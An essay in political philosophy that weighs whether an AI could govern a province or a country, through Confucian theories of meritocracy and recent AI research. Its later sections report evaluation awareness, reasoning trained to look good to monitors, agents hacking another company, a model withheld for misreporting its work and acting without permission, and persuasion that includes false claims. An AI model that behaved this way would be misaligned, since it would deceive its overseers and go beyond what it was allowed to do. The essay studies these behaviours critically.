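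Baldwin Wong, in *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?*, argues that rule by a virtuous elite would be unstable even if the selection worked. People in modern societies disagree about what a government should do, so they also disagree about who is excellent at governing. Those who disagree with the elite find the government strange and distant, and have little chance to influence it. They become apathetic about politics until the government badly harms their basic interests, then riot, and then become apathetic again. In a democracy, the same people might stop protesting and wait for the next election.

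Citizens of Bai's hybrid regime could also wait for an election, but the prospect of one would calm them only if the lower house could change something. Wong's objection is therefore much more serious for the regime Tang describes than for one in which the elected house has real power.

Patten makes a different prediction about stability. He expects people who have liberal rights but limited democracy to use those rights to speak, assemble and march for more democracy. The regime will then have to take away their rights or give in. This seems to be the hardest objection for Bai, because he is committed to those rights. He could hope that people who are happy with the regime's results won't march. But the regime would then depend on keeping them happy, and it would be tempted to influence their opinions as well as improve the results.

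### Ruler, member or adviser

Bai's theory gives little support to the AI candidate as sole ruler. His hybrid regime divides power between two houses, and a single system that governed alone would replace both. His argument from achievement is also hard to apply to an AI, because it concerns human beings who all start with the same four beginnings.

Bai wants power to go to people with the moral, practical and intellectual capabilities to care for the people. The AI candidate's record in its province is good evidence of the practical and intellectual capabilities. It also has no family to favor, so it could treat ten million people alike. This impartiality might be an improvement on human compassion, or it might be the detached kind of compassion that Bai distrusts.

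A seat in the merit-based chamber is easier to defend. The candidate could probably pass any written examination, it has ten years of experience, and with one vote among two hundred it could not decide anything alone. The chamber would need a rule against seating several copies, because they might vote as a bloc. Debate would also be a concern, since a member who wins nearly every argument, whether human or machine, has more power than a single vote provides.

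An AI adviser would have no vote. Human members would be accountable for how they used its advice, which they could compare with advice from a rival system. After years of good advice, they might stop checking it, and the adviser would then in effect be governing. But they could still dismiss it without interrupting the work of government.

An AI adviser might also weaken Bai's case for the merit-based chamber. He limits voters' power partly because they are ignorant and demagogues mislead them. If the farmer could ask a reliable system how the tariff had affected grain prices, her opinion of it would deserve more weight. The advice would not make her care about foreigners or future generations, so part of his case would still hold. She would also need a way to tell a reliable adviser from a merely persuasive one.

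### Satisfaction under a persuasive ruler

People may find this very difficult. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They were randomly assigned to talk with a human or an AI and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

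The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. All except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
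| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

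The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

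Bai hopes that his elite would be less susceptible to misinformation than the general public. The experiments support this only slightly. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively a lot. These figures do not measure how easily either group changed its mind, and none of the participants were legislators. But the results give no reason to think a chamber of well-informed people would be safe from a persuasive colleague.

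The participants were judging policies, which Bai already thinks most people do badly, rather than whether their own lives were going well. Talk will not convince a hungry farmer that she has eaten, but it could change what she blames her government for. In the experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If the candidate made that many claims to the farmer about the harvest and the neighbouring provinces, she might be satisfied with the late grain, and some of the claims could be false without her noticing. Mencius watched what people did as well as what they said, but the donations suggest that an AI can influence what people do too, at least when only a pound is at stake.

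The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But a ruler can talk to people every week, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. They also tested only text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers, so a candidate that people had known for ten years might be more or less persuasive.

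These findings suggest rules for any state that wants to use satisfaction as evidence. It could bar the candidate from discussing its record with citizens for several months before a vote, and limit the length and speed of its messages at all times. An independent office could measure hunger, illness and waiting times, so that the elected house could compare what people say with how they live. The candidate's opponents could have an equally capable system to argue their side.

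All of this would be easier to enforce against an adviser than against a ruler. If the candidate ran the schools, the statistics office and the public information service, it would influence much of what citizens heard about it. The elected house would have to take those services away from it before public satisfaction would be good evidence that it governed well.

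## Machines as servants: Daniel Bell and Wang Pei on AI

None of the three theories of government described so far was written with machines in mind, so the conclusions drawn from them about the AI candidate are inferences. *Just Hierarchy* (2020), by Bell and Wang Pei, a specialist in Daoism at Fudan University, discusses machines directly. One chapter defends rule by officials selected on merit, and another argues that machines should be slaves.

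Bell and Wang begin *The Case for Hierarchy* (2020), a Palladium essay drawn from the book, with an imaginary country called Equality. Its people treat one another as equals whatever their age or position, and extend the same respect to animals and intelligent machines. Bell and Wang think trying to build such a country would be dangerous, and cite the mass violence of China's Cultural Revolution. They argue that large societies need some hierarchy to organise themselves, so it is more useful to ask which hierarchies are good. In a summary on Warp, Weft, and Way, a blog about Chinese philosophy, they explain that good hierarchies vary with the relationship, whereas bad ones are all fixed and benefit the powerful at the expense of everyone below.

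| Relation | What justifies the hierarchy |
| --- | --- |
| Intimates, such as parents and children | Roles shift, as when grown children take charge of frail parents |
| Rulers and citizens | Rulers serve the people, and the two sides trust each other |
| Strong and weak states | Both benefit |
| Humans and animals | Humans dominate animals but are not cruel to them |
| Humans and machines | Machines serve humans as slaves serve a master |

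Machines are the only subordinates in Bell and Wang's account that get nothing in return. They must serve "without any regard for the machine's interests", whereas even animals are owed protection from cruelty.

### From Marx to the master-slave relation

The argument starts from the claim that machines have no consciousness or feelings. A washing machine has no interests, so its owner doesn't wrong it by running it all night. People build machines for human purposes, and only those purposes justify building them.

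Bell and Wang take their main purpose from Marx, who argued that competition forces capitalists to keep improving their machinery until it can produce enough for everyone. Under "higher communism", machines would then do the necessary work and people would be free to develop as they liked. Workers, whom Marx saw as enslaved by machines under capitalism, would become the machines' masters.

Advanced AI could reverse this relation again. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Bell and Wang expect only ethical dilemmas from AI in the short to medium term. In the long term, they want protection against the danger described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that machines much cleverer than people might pursue their own goals and use humans as a resource.

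Here Bell and Wang disagree with Marx, who expected the state to wither away under communism. They think a strong state will always be necessary to keep malevolent AI under control, and they call for "a strong and capable pro-human organization" that represents the interests of most people.

In a reply to the philosopher Stephen Angle's review, *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Bell has since said that the slave metaphor is "not exact" and that "master-servant" might have been better. The original metaphor is confusing as well as ugly. Slavery is wrong because the slave is a person with a life of her own. If a machine has no interests, it is a tool, and if it does have interests, the word "slave" suggests that we are wronging it.

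The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a similar proposal in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). Zhu explains that by "slaves" Bryson meant servants that people own, and that she was warning against treating robots as persons. She worried that people would spend time and money on robots instead of on one another.

### Who would restrain the machines

Bell tells Angle that the best protection would be an enforceable international agreement on dangerous AI, built from the bottom up, but he doubts that this is feasible. His second choice is leadership by a communist party that is truly committed to higher communism. In their book, Bell and Wang prefer the Chinese Communist Party to Silicon Valley companies. They argue that companies seek profit and will resist regulation, while the party's stated purpose is to serve the people. They want China to set an example by regulating its own AI research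 first.

A stated purpose is weak evidence of what an organisation will do. A party that does not seek profit may still want AI to watch its critics or to get ahead of a rival state. Bell says in the same reply that the gap between the ideal and the reality of Chinese meritocracy has been growing. A state able to control very powerful machines would probably use some of them, if only to watch the others, and its citizens would then need protection from the state.

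Bell and Wang give a good reason to keep a state. Zhu reads them as saying that AI requires more centralised or even authoritarian government, which is a much bigger claim. Elected governments already inspect nuclear power stations and license medicines, and the need to regulate a dangerous technology does not by itself determine how we should choose the regulators.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a political solution on a larger scale. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Jeffrey Ding summarises an essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to human existence. Zhao separates this threat from four nearer-term worries: the choices of self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons.

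Zhao sets out basic conditions for safety. Humanity would need practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines did not have to compete for it. Engineers would build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to change its own programming. Politics would also have to change along the lines of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of a single political order for the whole world.

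The first two conditions look fragile. Plentiful energy would not prevent conflict over a machine's other goals, and a system that could not safely alter itself might build a successor or persuade an engineer to make the changes. The political condition addresses a gap in Bell and Wang's second choice, since China cannot control a system built in California. But Bell and Wang reject a single world order as deeply unrealistic and prefer two regional hierarchies, led by China and the United States. Those two powers would still have to agree on AI, so even this plan needs some of the cooperation that Bell fears is unachievable.

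Zhao later wrote a book on AI, published in 2022, which Zhou reviews in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhao does not claim to have solved the problem. In his endorsement of a colleague's book on superintelligence, which appears on a page that Fudan University (2026) published in June, he writes that every strategy so far has shortcomings and may fail.

### If machines could feel

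Bell and Wang's first premise might stop being true. Bell allows that machines may become more like humans, and it is conceivable that one will be able to suffer. What would his theory imply in that case?

In their chapter on animals in *Just Hierarchy*, Bell and Wang hold that how much concern we owe an animal depends on its capacity to suffer and its relations with human beings (quoted in Chen's 2021 review of the book). If the same standard applied to machines, an owner would owe some concern to a machine that suffered when overworked.

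A machine with feelings could claim protection from cruelty, but it would not become eligible to govern. Animals can suffer too, and in Bell and Wang's view they remain subordinate to humans however much they feel. Bell and Wang note that when zookeepers in Cincinnati killed a gorilla that seemed to threaten a child, few people disputed the principle that human lives come first.

The theory also gives us more reason to fear such a machine. Bell says the chapter grew out of the worry that AI could make humans its slaves or servants. A machine with interests of its own would have a motive to put them ahead of ours. So I think the argument excludes AI rule almost in principle, even though its premise about feeling would, by itself, exclude it only for now.

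Bell and Wang might add that political hierarchy is a relation between citizens. They accept that all citizens have the same basic moral and legal status, and an official ranks above the others only in her official role. A machine is not a citizen, but a parliament could make it one by law, and Bell and Wang would still have to explain why it shouldn't.

Angle would rather we understood our relations with the rest of the cosmos as different degrees of kinship, with care, reciprocity and learning on both sides. He starts from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian whose *Western Inscription* describes Heaven and Earth as our parents, all people as our brothers and sisters, and all things as our companions. Angle still sees a place for hierarchy, provided it is humane, and he agrees with the scholar Aaron Stalnaker that many modern societies wrongly treat dependence on others as a kind of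 illness.

This would replace ownership of machines with a very distant family tie to them. People could still give a machine orders, but they would have to consider what they owed it. The tie would not obviously qualify the machine to rule. In the *Western Inscription*, the ruler is the eldest son of our common parents, and so one of the siblings, whereas a machine would be a companion at best.

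Bell finds Zhang Zai's view "very obscure" and asks how it would change his conclusions about animals. His complaint has some force for machines too, because if all things are our companions, kinship alone won't tell an engineer whether a computer deserves more care than a stone. Still, Angle's approach seems better suited to uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether a machine can feel may treat it as a distant relative and try to find out, whereas Bell and Wang's master has already decided that it can't.

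### Cars, caregivers and teachers

In his April essay *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) discusses more ordinary machines, drawing on what he says Wang wrote in the book's fifth chapter. Bell uses "Confucian Communism" to mean China's mainstream political culture. The Confucian half values humane relationships, beginning with the family, and the communist half values creative work.

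Self-driving cars fit both halves of Bell and Wang's view. A passenger who doesn't have to drive can talk to the people she loves, or write or paint. Zhu describes a further point in *Just Hierarchy*, about manners. If considerate owners program their cars to give way and reckless owners don't, the considerate ones will keep losing out and will eventually change their settings. Bell and Wang would therefore make giving way the default for every car.

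Caregiving robots are harder for a Confucian to judge. Bell welcomes them if they let elderly or disabled people spend better time with their families. He worries that people will become attached to a machine because they wrongly believe it is attached to them, and he suggests making the robots ugly. The book supports restricting a cute robot if it took over all of a family's caregiving and convinced the parents that it truly cared for them, so that they came to love it more than their own children.

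Bell would use an AI teacher only where having a human one is impossible. A good Confucian teacher wins a student's trust, adapts the teaching to her and sets her an example, and after lessons the class may go out to eat, drink and sing together.

A passenger wants to get home and doesn't need a relationship with the driver, while a student learns partly through her relationship with the teacher. Governing involves both kinds of work, though Bell's essay does not discuss rulers. Renewing a fishing licence is like driving, and if a machine did it, the official would have time to visit the harbour and hear why the catch was poor. Earning trust and setting an example are closer to teaching, and Bell and Wang make trust a condition of legitimate rule. By analogy, an AI governor would be a second choice, perhaps acceptable in a province where every human governor had been corrupt.

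The analogy is weaker for national leaders, because most citizens never meet them. In a village, people know the head personally and would lose much more if a machine replaced her. Bell's concern for relationships is therefore strongest at the bottom of government, while his fear of machines taking control is strongest at the top. Both may be weaker in the middle, where the AI candidate governs and where *The China Model* recommends experiments. But in that model leaders qualify for the top by succeeding in a province, so a successful experiment would soon raise the question of whether a machine should lead the country, which Bell wants to keep closed.

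His advice about ugly robots would be easy to apply to government. The candidate could write to citizens in the impersonal style of a tax form, without sending birthday greetings or claiming to share their sorrow after a flood.

### When people defer to a tool

Zhu, who teaches at Virginia Tech, turns Bell and Wang's remarks into two theses for the ethics of AI. The first is that AI systems are merely tools, so designers should give them a lower moral standing than humans. The second is that we should judge an AI system by whether it helps people fulfil the obligations of their roles as parents, children, teachers or citizens.

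He then raises a difficulty for the first thesis. Robots that work with autistic children often have to look or behave like people. A child may come to see such a robot as having a mind of its own. Her parents and doctors may think it knows more than they do, and pay less attention to her treatment. The robot then affects how the adults carry out their duties, so it is no longer just a tool.

Zhu imagines Bell and Wang replying that engineers should make robots less human. A robot could deliberately fail at some tasks, or refuse them, to show people its limits, and it could require a person's attention before continuing. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save mine-detecting robots, and Zhu suggests not giving such machines human or animal names.

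These measures would help limit people's affection for machines but not their deference to them. As Zhu recognises, people would still have to decide whether to value the robot's judgement or the doctor's more. A doctor who dislikes a machine may still follow its advice because it has been right two hundred times. Someone who dislikes how the AI candidate writes could defer to its budget for the same reason. A governing system that failed on purpose to remind people of its limits might also harm them, for example by delaying a pension.

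The two theses are also in tension. Zhu says that a companion robot has more moral obligations to the elderly person it looks after than to a stranger, though it should call for help if it sees a stranger fall. But a tool has no obligations to anyone. Zhu could mean only that designers should program the robot to give priority to its owner, which would be consistent with the first thesis. If the robot really has a role with duties, however, it is already more like a junior official than a tool.

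The second thesis has its own problem, because some roles are oppressive. Zhu gives the example of an app for tracking a partner's location. Using it could express care or make it easier to control her. He points out that Bell has elsewhere accepted that roles need to be judged by more fundamental moral principles. This must also apply to the role of political subject. If a system helped people play that role well by making them more obedient to a bad government, that would make the system worse.

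### Ability as a qualification and a threat

In *Just Hierarchy*, ability and public spirit still entitle China's unelected officials to rule. Bell and Wang mention Plato, who wanted to take away his rulers' property and families so that they would serve only the community. The AI candidate has no property or family, and if it works as Bell and Wang think a machine should, it serves people with no regard for itself. So it is strange that selfless service entitles human officials to command, while a machine that serves in the same way is only expected to obey.

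Bell's quickest answer would be that different relations have different principles. He calls this the main argument of the book and complains that Angle's review doesn't mention it. But an AI governor would stand in two such relations at once, as a machine among humans and as a ruler among citizens. People often do the same. A mayor may defer to her mother at dinner, but her mother still has to pay the fines the mayor sets. Bell and Wang need to explain why being a machine should outweigh everything else about the governor.

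One possible reason is that only something with a will can serve willingly. Here, as with Chan's idea of commitment, a machine without desires gives up nothing by serving, which would explain why its selflessness earns it no authority. This explanation assumes that the machine has no interests, and it also depends on the harder question of whether a machine could ever be a *junzi*.

A better reason concerns ability. Bell and Wang treat superior ability as a qualification in human officials but, in their chapter on machines, as the threat. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because an official of above-average ability still has colleagues who can spot her mistakes, and she will grow old. Bell and Wang approve of ranking by age partly because the young eventually take over from the old. A machine that was far abler than everyone else and never aged could make its position permanent,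 and they call a hierarchy bad if it is permanent and benefits those at the top.

This reason doesn't depend on what machines feel, and I think it is the best one available to Bell and Wang. But it creates a problem for Bell, because if the danger is a ruler whom the people cannot remove, then a party that never faces a competitive election is dangerous too. He could reply that the party's leaders are mortal and that new people keep joining it, but this only shows that the party is less dangerous than the machine.

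The reason also leaves room for a less powerful machine. If humans could overrule the AI candidate, replace it and govern without it, it would not have reversed the relation between master and servant, even if it did most of a governor's work. In the Center on National Security's interview *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations* (2020), Bell says that the political community must make sure machines serve human needs. A province could try to meet this condition by regularly overruling the candidate, on large matters as well as small ones, and checking that it complied. The province would have to keep doing so, since servants have come to govern before.

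## Whether a machine could be tested for virtue

Confucians want an official to be a *junzi*, an exemplary person who would use power well even if nobody were checking. This virtue is different from obedience, since Confucius told his disciple to oppose a ruler to his face. A province that regularly overrules the AI candidate will find out whether the AI obeys, but not whether it is a *junzi*. Before asking how to test a machine for such a character, we need to know whether a machine could have one.

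### An artificial junzi

Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, argues that engineers could build something close to an artificial *junzi*. The usual plan for an ethical machine is to make it follow general moral rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Seok objects that such rules conflict with one another and cannot deal with exceptional cases. Confucian ethics starts from roles instead. A daughter, a teacher and a magistrate have different duties, and each learns hers by dealing with particular people. Seok wants AI systems to learn similarly, by taking on a role, recognising who they are dealing with and developing the habits that the relationship requires. He complains that today's chatbots treat everyone as an anonymous user.

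He thinks perfect Confucian virtue would be very hard to build with current technology, but that a system could learn to recognise the duties of its role and become disposed to carry them out. He has friends, advisers and companions in mind, and a governor is a harder case. The AI candidate has only forms and records for most of its ten million people. A human governor also deals with strangers, but she can extend to them the care she first learned in her family. The candidate would have no such care to extend unless it had first served somewhere small enough to get to know people, such as a village clinic.

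*The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) describes a proposal by Li Chenyang, a philosopher based in Singapore, to give AI systems, especially those that care for people, a humane "heart" of the kind Mencius described. Mencius said that this heart separates humans from beasts. Li interprets this as a distinction between moral beings and other beings, rather than between species, so a machine with the right heart could count as moral. In practice, Li suggests a "no-hurting" principle that would override a machine's other instructions.

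Li's principle might suit a nursing robot, but it could paralyse a governor. Closing a market during an epidemic hurts the traders, and leaving it open hurts their customers, so a system that stopped whenever it foresaw harm could not choose either option. The principle also replaces a feeling with a function that doesn't require one, since an alarm could detect Mencius's child at the well and go off without feeling anything.

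Li prefers rules for many other machines, following Xunzi, who thought that people become good only because society trains them. On Xunzi's view, human virtue is itself artificial, so training by engineers doesn't count against a machine's good behavior. Li adds that Confucians expect people to reach different levels of virtue, so they could accept a machine as a moral agent without treating it as a human's equal.

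### Feeling, body and self-cultivation

Di Toro doubts that a machine could have a humane heart. The Chinese word *xin*, often translated "heart-mind", covers thought, emotion and desire together, and Chinese philosophers did not separate it from the body. She asks whether virtues can exist without a body, and whether something that feels nothing can have empathy. Gan Chunsong, a Chinese philosopher whose work she discusses, argues that people learn through joy and frustration, and that a teacher helps them restrain their desires, which a system without desires could not learn to do.

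Shame matters here as well as compassion, because Mencius thought that shame grows into rightness. An official who lies to a widow about her pension and blushes when she finds out has the shame from which rightness could grow. If a machine tells the same lie and its engineers correct it, it may then write honest letters about pensions but still lie about taxes.

Nobody knows whether an AI system feels anything, so these objections don't prove that a machine lacks virtue. But they help to explain why Confucians care about feeling, which makes a governor's conduct more predictable. If her people's hunger distresses her, they can expect her to open the granary in a kind of famine she has never faced, even if no law tells her to. Something else might make a machine's conduct predictable, but its engineers would have to say what it was.

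The *junzi* also forms his own character, whereas engineers form a machine's. It is not clear how much this matters. Joo and Song quote Confucius, who ranked people born knowing the Way above those who have to learn it. Another Confucian classic, the *Doctrine of the Mean*, says that they all end up with the same knowledge. A machine that was virtuous when built might therefore count as born with this knowledge. But Joo and Song argue that Confucians judged people by their effort, not their starting point, and it is hard to say what effort would mean for a machine.

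Confucius also distinguished learning for one's own improvement from learning to impress others. AI training looks more like the second. Reinforcement learning, for example, scores what a model does and strengthens whatever earned a high score. Bell's co-author, Wang (2026), adds in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship* that Confucians value solitude devoted to self-cultivation, especially for the exemplary person. A model that runs only when someone gives it a task has no such solitude.

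### "The junzi is not a tool"

Confucius says in passage 2.12 of the *Analects*, his collected sayings, that the *junzi* is not a vessel, or tool (*junzi bu qi*). Seok treats this as a serious challenge to his own view, because a computer program looks like a clear example of a tool.

When Confucius says that the *junzi* is not a vessel, he may mean only that the *junzi* is not a narrow specialist, since a vessel usually has one purpose. That would exclude a chess program, but not a system that can draft a budget, plan a vaccination campaign and answer a widow's letter. Di Toro goes further and concludes that nobody can use a *junzi* as a tool, because a *junzi* has his own sense of what is right as well as ability. If his superior orders him to cheat the poor, he will refuse, however good he would be at it.

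Neither Seok nor Di Toro applies the passage to a machine in high office, where it creates a dilemma. If the AI candidate is only a tool, it lacks the character that Confucians require of a ruler, and whoever uses it is the one governing. If it has that character, nobody can rightly own it, since an owner could sell it, switch it off or retrain it to cheat the poor. So the company that built the candidate must give up ownership if it offers the country a *junzi*.

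Bell and Wang, who want machines to be servants, would say that the candidate is a tool and should not rule. On this view, it could still do important work under a human superior without being a *junzi*. Confucius told his disciple Zigong, a gifted diplomat, that he was a vessel. When Zigong asked what kind, Confucius named a precious one used in sacrifices (*Analects* 5.4).

Setting the candidate free would end the wrong of owning it but create a greater danger. A human *junzi* who disagrees with the government can resign and go home. A system far more capable than any official, with no owner and no obligation to stop when told, could become the permanent ruler that Bell and Wang fear. An independent body might instead act as the candidate's guardian, with the power to correct and remove it but no right to sell it or profit from it. However, a ward doesn't normally govern her guardians,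 so this solution is better suited to a machine whose character is still developing than to one that is ready to rule.

### Examinations

Even if a machine could be a *junzi*, someone would have to recognise it as one. In *Analects* 2.10, Confucius advises looking at what a man does, why he does it and what he is content with, and asks how the man could then hide his character. An empire with thousands of candidates for office needed a quicker method, and from the Song dynasty (960–1279) onwards, written examinations on the Confucian classics were the main route into government.

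Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential Confucian of the period, was one of the examinations' sharpest critics. According to Joo and Song, he complained that examiners set increasingly obscure questions and that candidates tried to please them with clever, polished answers. He said that men who wrote well about integrity were not honest themselves, because they treated integrity only as an essay topic. He thought someone who gave seven-tenths of his effort to real study and three-tenths to the examinations might still learn something about morality, but that the reverse would ruin him. He proposed reforms, but doubted that any examination could be used to distinguish virtuous people from those pretending to be virtuous.

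Joo and Song extend this criticism to Bell and Bai. They argue that examinations can test knowledge of law or economics, but that success also depends on family background and coaching and is weak evidence of character. They regard a civil service chosen this way as ordinary technocracy. The criticism seems more damaging to Bai than to Bell, who does not rely on examinations to find virtue.

A language model is the kind of candidate Zhu Xi complained about. Its training data probably includes the classics and much commentary on them, so it can write a fine essay on integrity regardless of how it would handle public money.

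Even tests of ability are difficult to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with neutral, standard software and 99.9% with special software that its competitors could not use, according to Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*. The software around a model can greatly affect its score, for instance by managing what the model remembers from earlier moves.

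The lower score allows a fairer comparison with other models, while the higher one may better predict what the system could do in an office that let it use its own tools. A ministry that published only one would mislead people. An earlier draft of the results had also put the higher score at 98.6%, and Stanford researchers attributed such differences to repeating tests under different conditions to improve the result. The test gives voters no information about a system's honesty, and the head of ARC Prize, which runs it, warned that even a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

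### A record in lower office

Mencius relied on a long record, such as Shun's 28-year trial. AI developers can't wait that long, so they put a model in simulated situations where it could lie or cheat, and watch what it does. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

The *Great Learning*, another Confucian classic, describes this difficulty in people. The petty man does every kind of wrong when he is alone, but when he meets a *junzi*, he hides what he has done and displays his good side. The *junzi* is therefore careful about his conduct when alone. AI researchers face the same problem with evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

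In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Such figures usually measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, so they may miss cases where a model detects a test without mentioning it.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic saw awareness of being tested rise steadily during the reinforcement learning of its model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also mistakenly let the training process act on the written reasoning of two later models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, Confucius's advice to look at a man's reasons would be much harder to apply to these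 models, because they would have learned which reasons to give.

Researchers try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether that awareness changes its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, discusses experiments that weakened a model's internal signs of suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, although he says that questions about cause and effect remain. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from an Anthropic safety report, in which suppressing awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, though the rate stayed below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

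Some evidence points the other way. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, cites experiments in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed sentences about being tested in the reasoning of models that anyone can download. They found little effect on behaviour. This may be compatible with the other results, because a model could still recognise a test after the sentence saying so is removed.

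It would be unwise to assume that models behave the same when they know they are being tested. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of models' conduct. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives a plausible reason for this. A model may seem more honest in a test if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew about the test.

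A real governor's record is better evidence than a simulation, because the governor's decisions affect real people. But if an AI candidate realizes that ten years of good government might win it control of the whole country, it could govern well for all ten years just to pass the test. A human could pretend too, but he would get tired, drink too much or confide in a friend. People have caught many hypocrites through such lapses, but this may not work on a machine.

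### The judgement of colleagues

Zhu Xi preferred recommendation to examination. He was certain that a few officers in a central ministry could not judge every official in the realm, whereas a local official who knew a man could say whether he had shown good judgement and a sense of responsibility. Bell, for a similar reason, thinks colleagues are the best judges of virtue. Joo and Song warn that recommendations invite favouritism, while an examination at least ignores a candidate's family.

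The human officials who have worked with the AI candidate for ten years know things that a test would miss, such as whether it reports its own mistakes before anyone complains, and whether it gives a minister and a clerk the same account of a failed dam. But they have seen only what it sent them. Some may also depend on it to do their jobs, and would be reluctant to say that it should be removed.

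The state could also ask other AI models to rate the candidate, as AI developers already do to judge their models' behaviour. A model could read every decision the candidate had made in ten years, including the two-page ones that no human auditor would open, and it would have no career to protect. But it might have the same faults as the candidate. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that different kinds of mind notice different errors, and that no single way of thinking can detect them all. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how well AI models rate one another, but it shows why the number of raters matters less than how different they are.

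Suppose each rater misses ten faults in every hundred. Two raters will both miss only about one of the hundred if their errors are independent, but all ten if they are copies of the same model and overlook the same things. A province could test for this by hiding a hundred known faults in the candidate's files and counting how many both raters missed. It would have to hide them well, because a rater that recognised the test might be more careful than usual.

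AI colleagues may also be accomplices. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* recounts that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. A reference from one of these agents for another would be weak evidence of virtue. Human colleagues also cover for one another, as imperial censors knew, but their different families, friends and ambitions make it harder to get hundreds of them to do the same wrong thing at once.

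The best raters of a candidate AI would be humans and competing companies' AI models, chosen by someone other than the candidate or its owner. Their agreement would be much better evidence of its virtue than unanimous approval from a thousand copies of it.

### Refusing office to GPT-6.1 Astra

Like a government appointing an official, a company releasing an AI model has to decide whether to trust it with power over other people's affairs. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using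 outside tools when this might be unsafe.

A Confucian could have made the same decision for the same reasons. Ability does not excuse dishonesty, and Confucius said that someone who does not hold an office should not plan its policies (*Analects* 8.14). Han Fei would have rejected the model too, for acting outside its post.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. Officials face the same trade-off. A magistrate who waits for written permission while people starve is no better than one who breaks into his neighbour's granary. A test that counted only unauthorised actions would select timid magistrates.

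The decision is encouraging because OpenAI made it against its commercial interests, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. But OpenAI was judging its own candidate with its own tests, much as the Organization Department does in China. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A state should at least require such checks before letting a model govern people.

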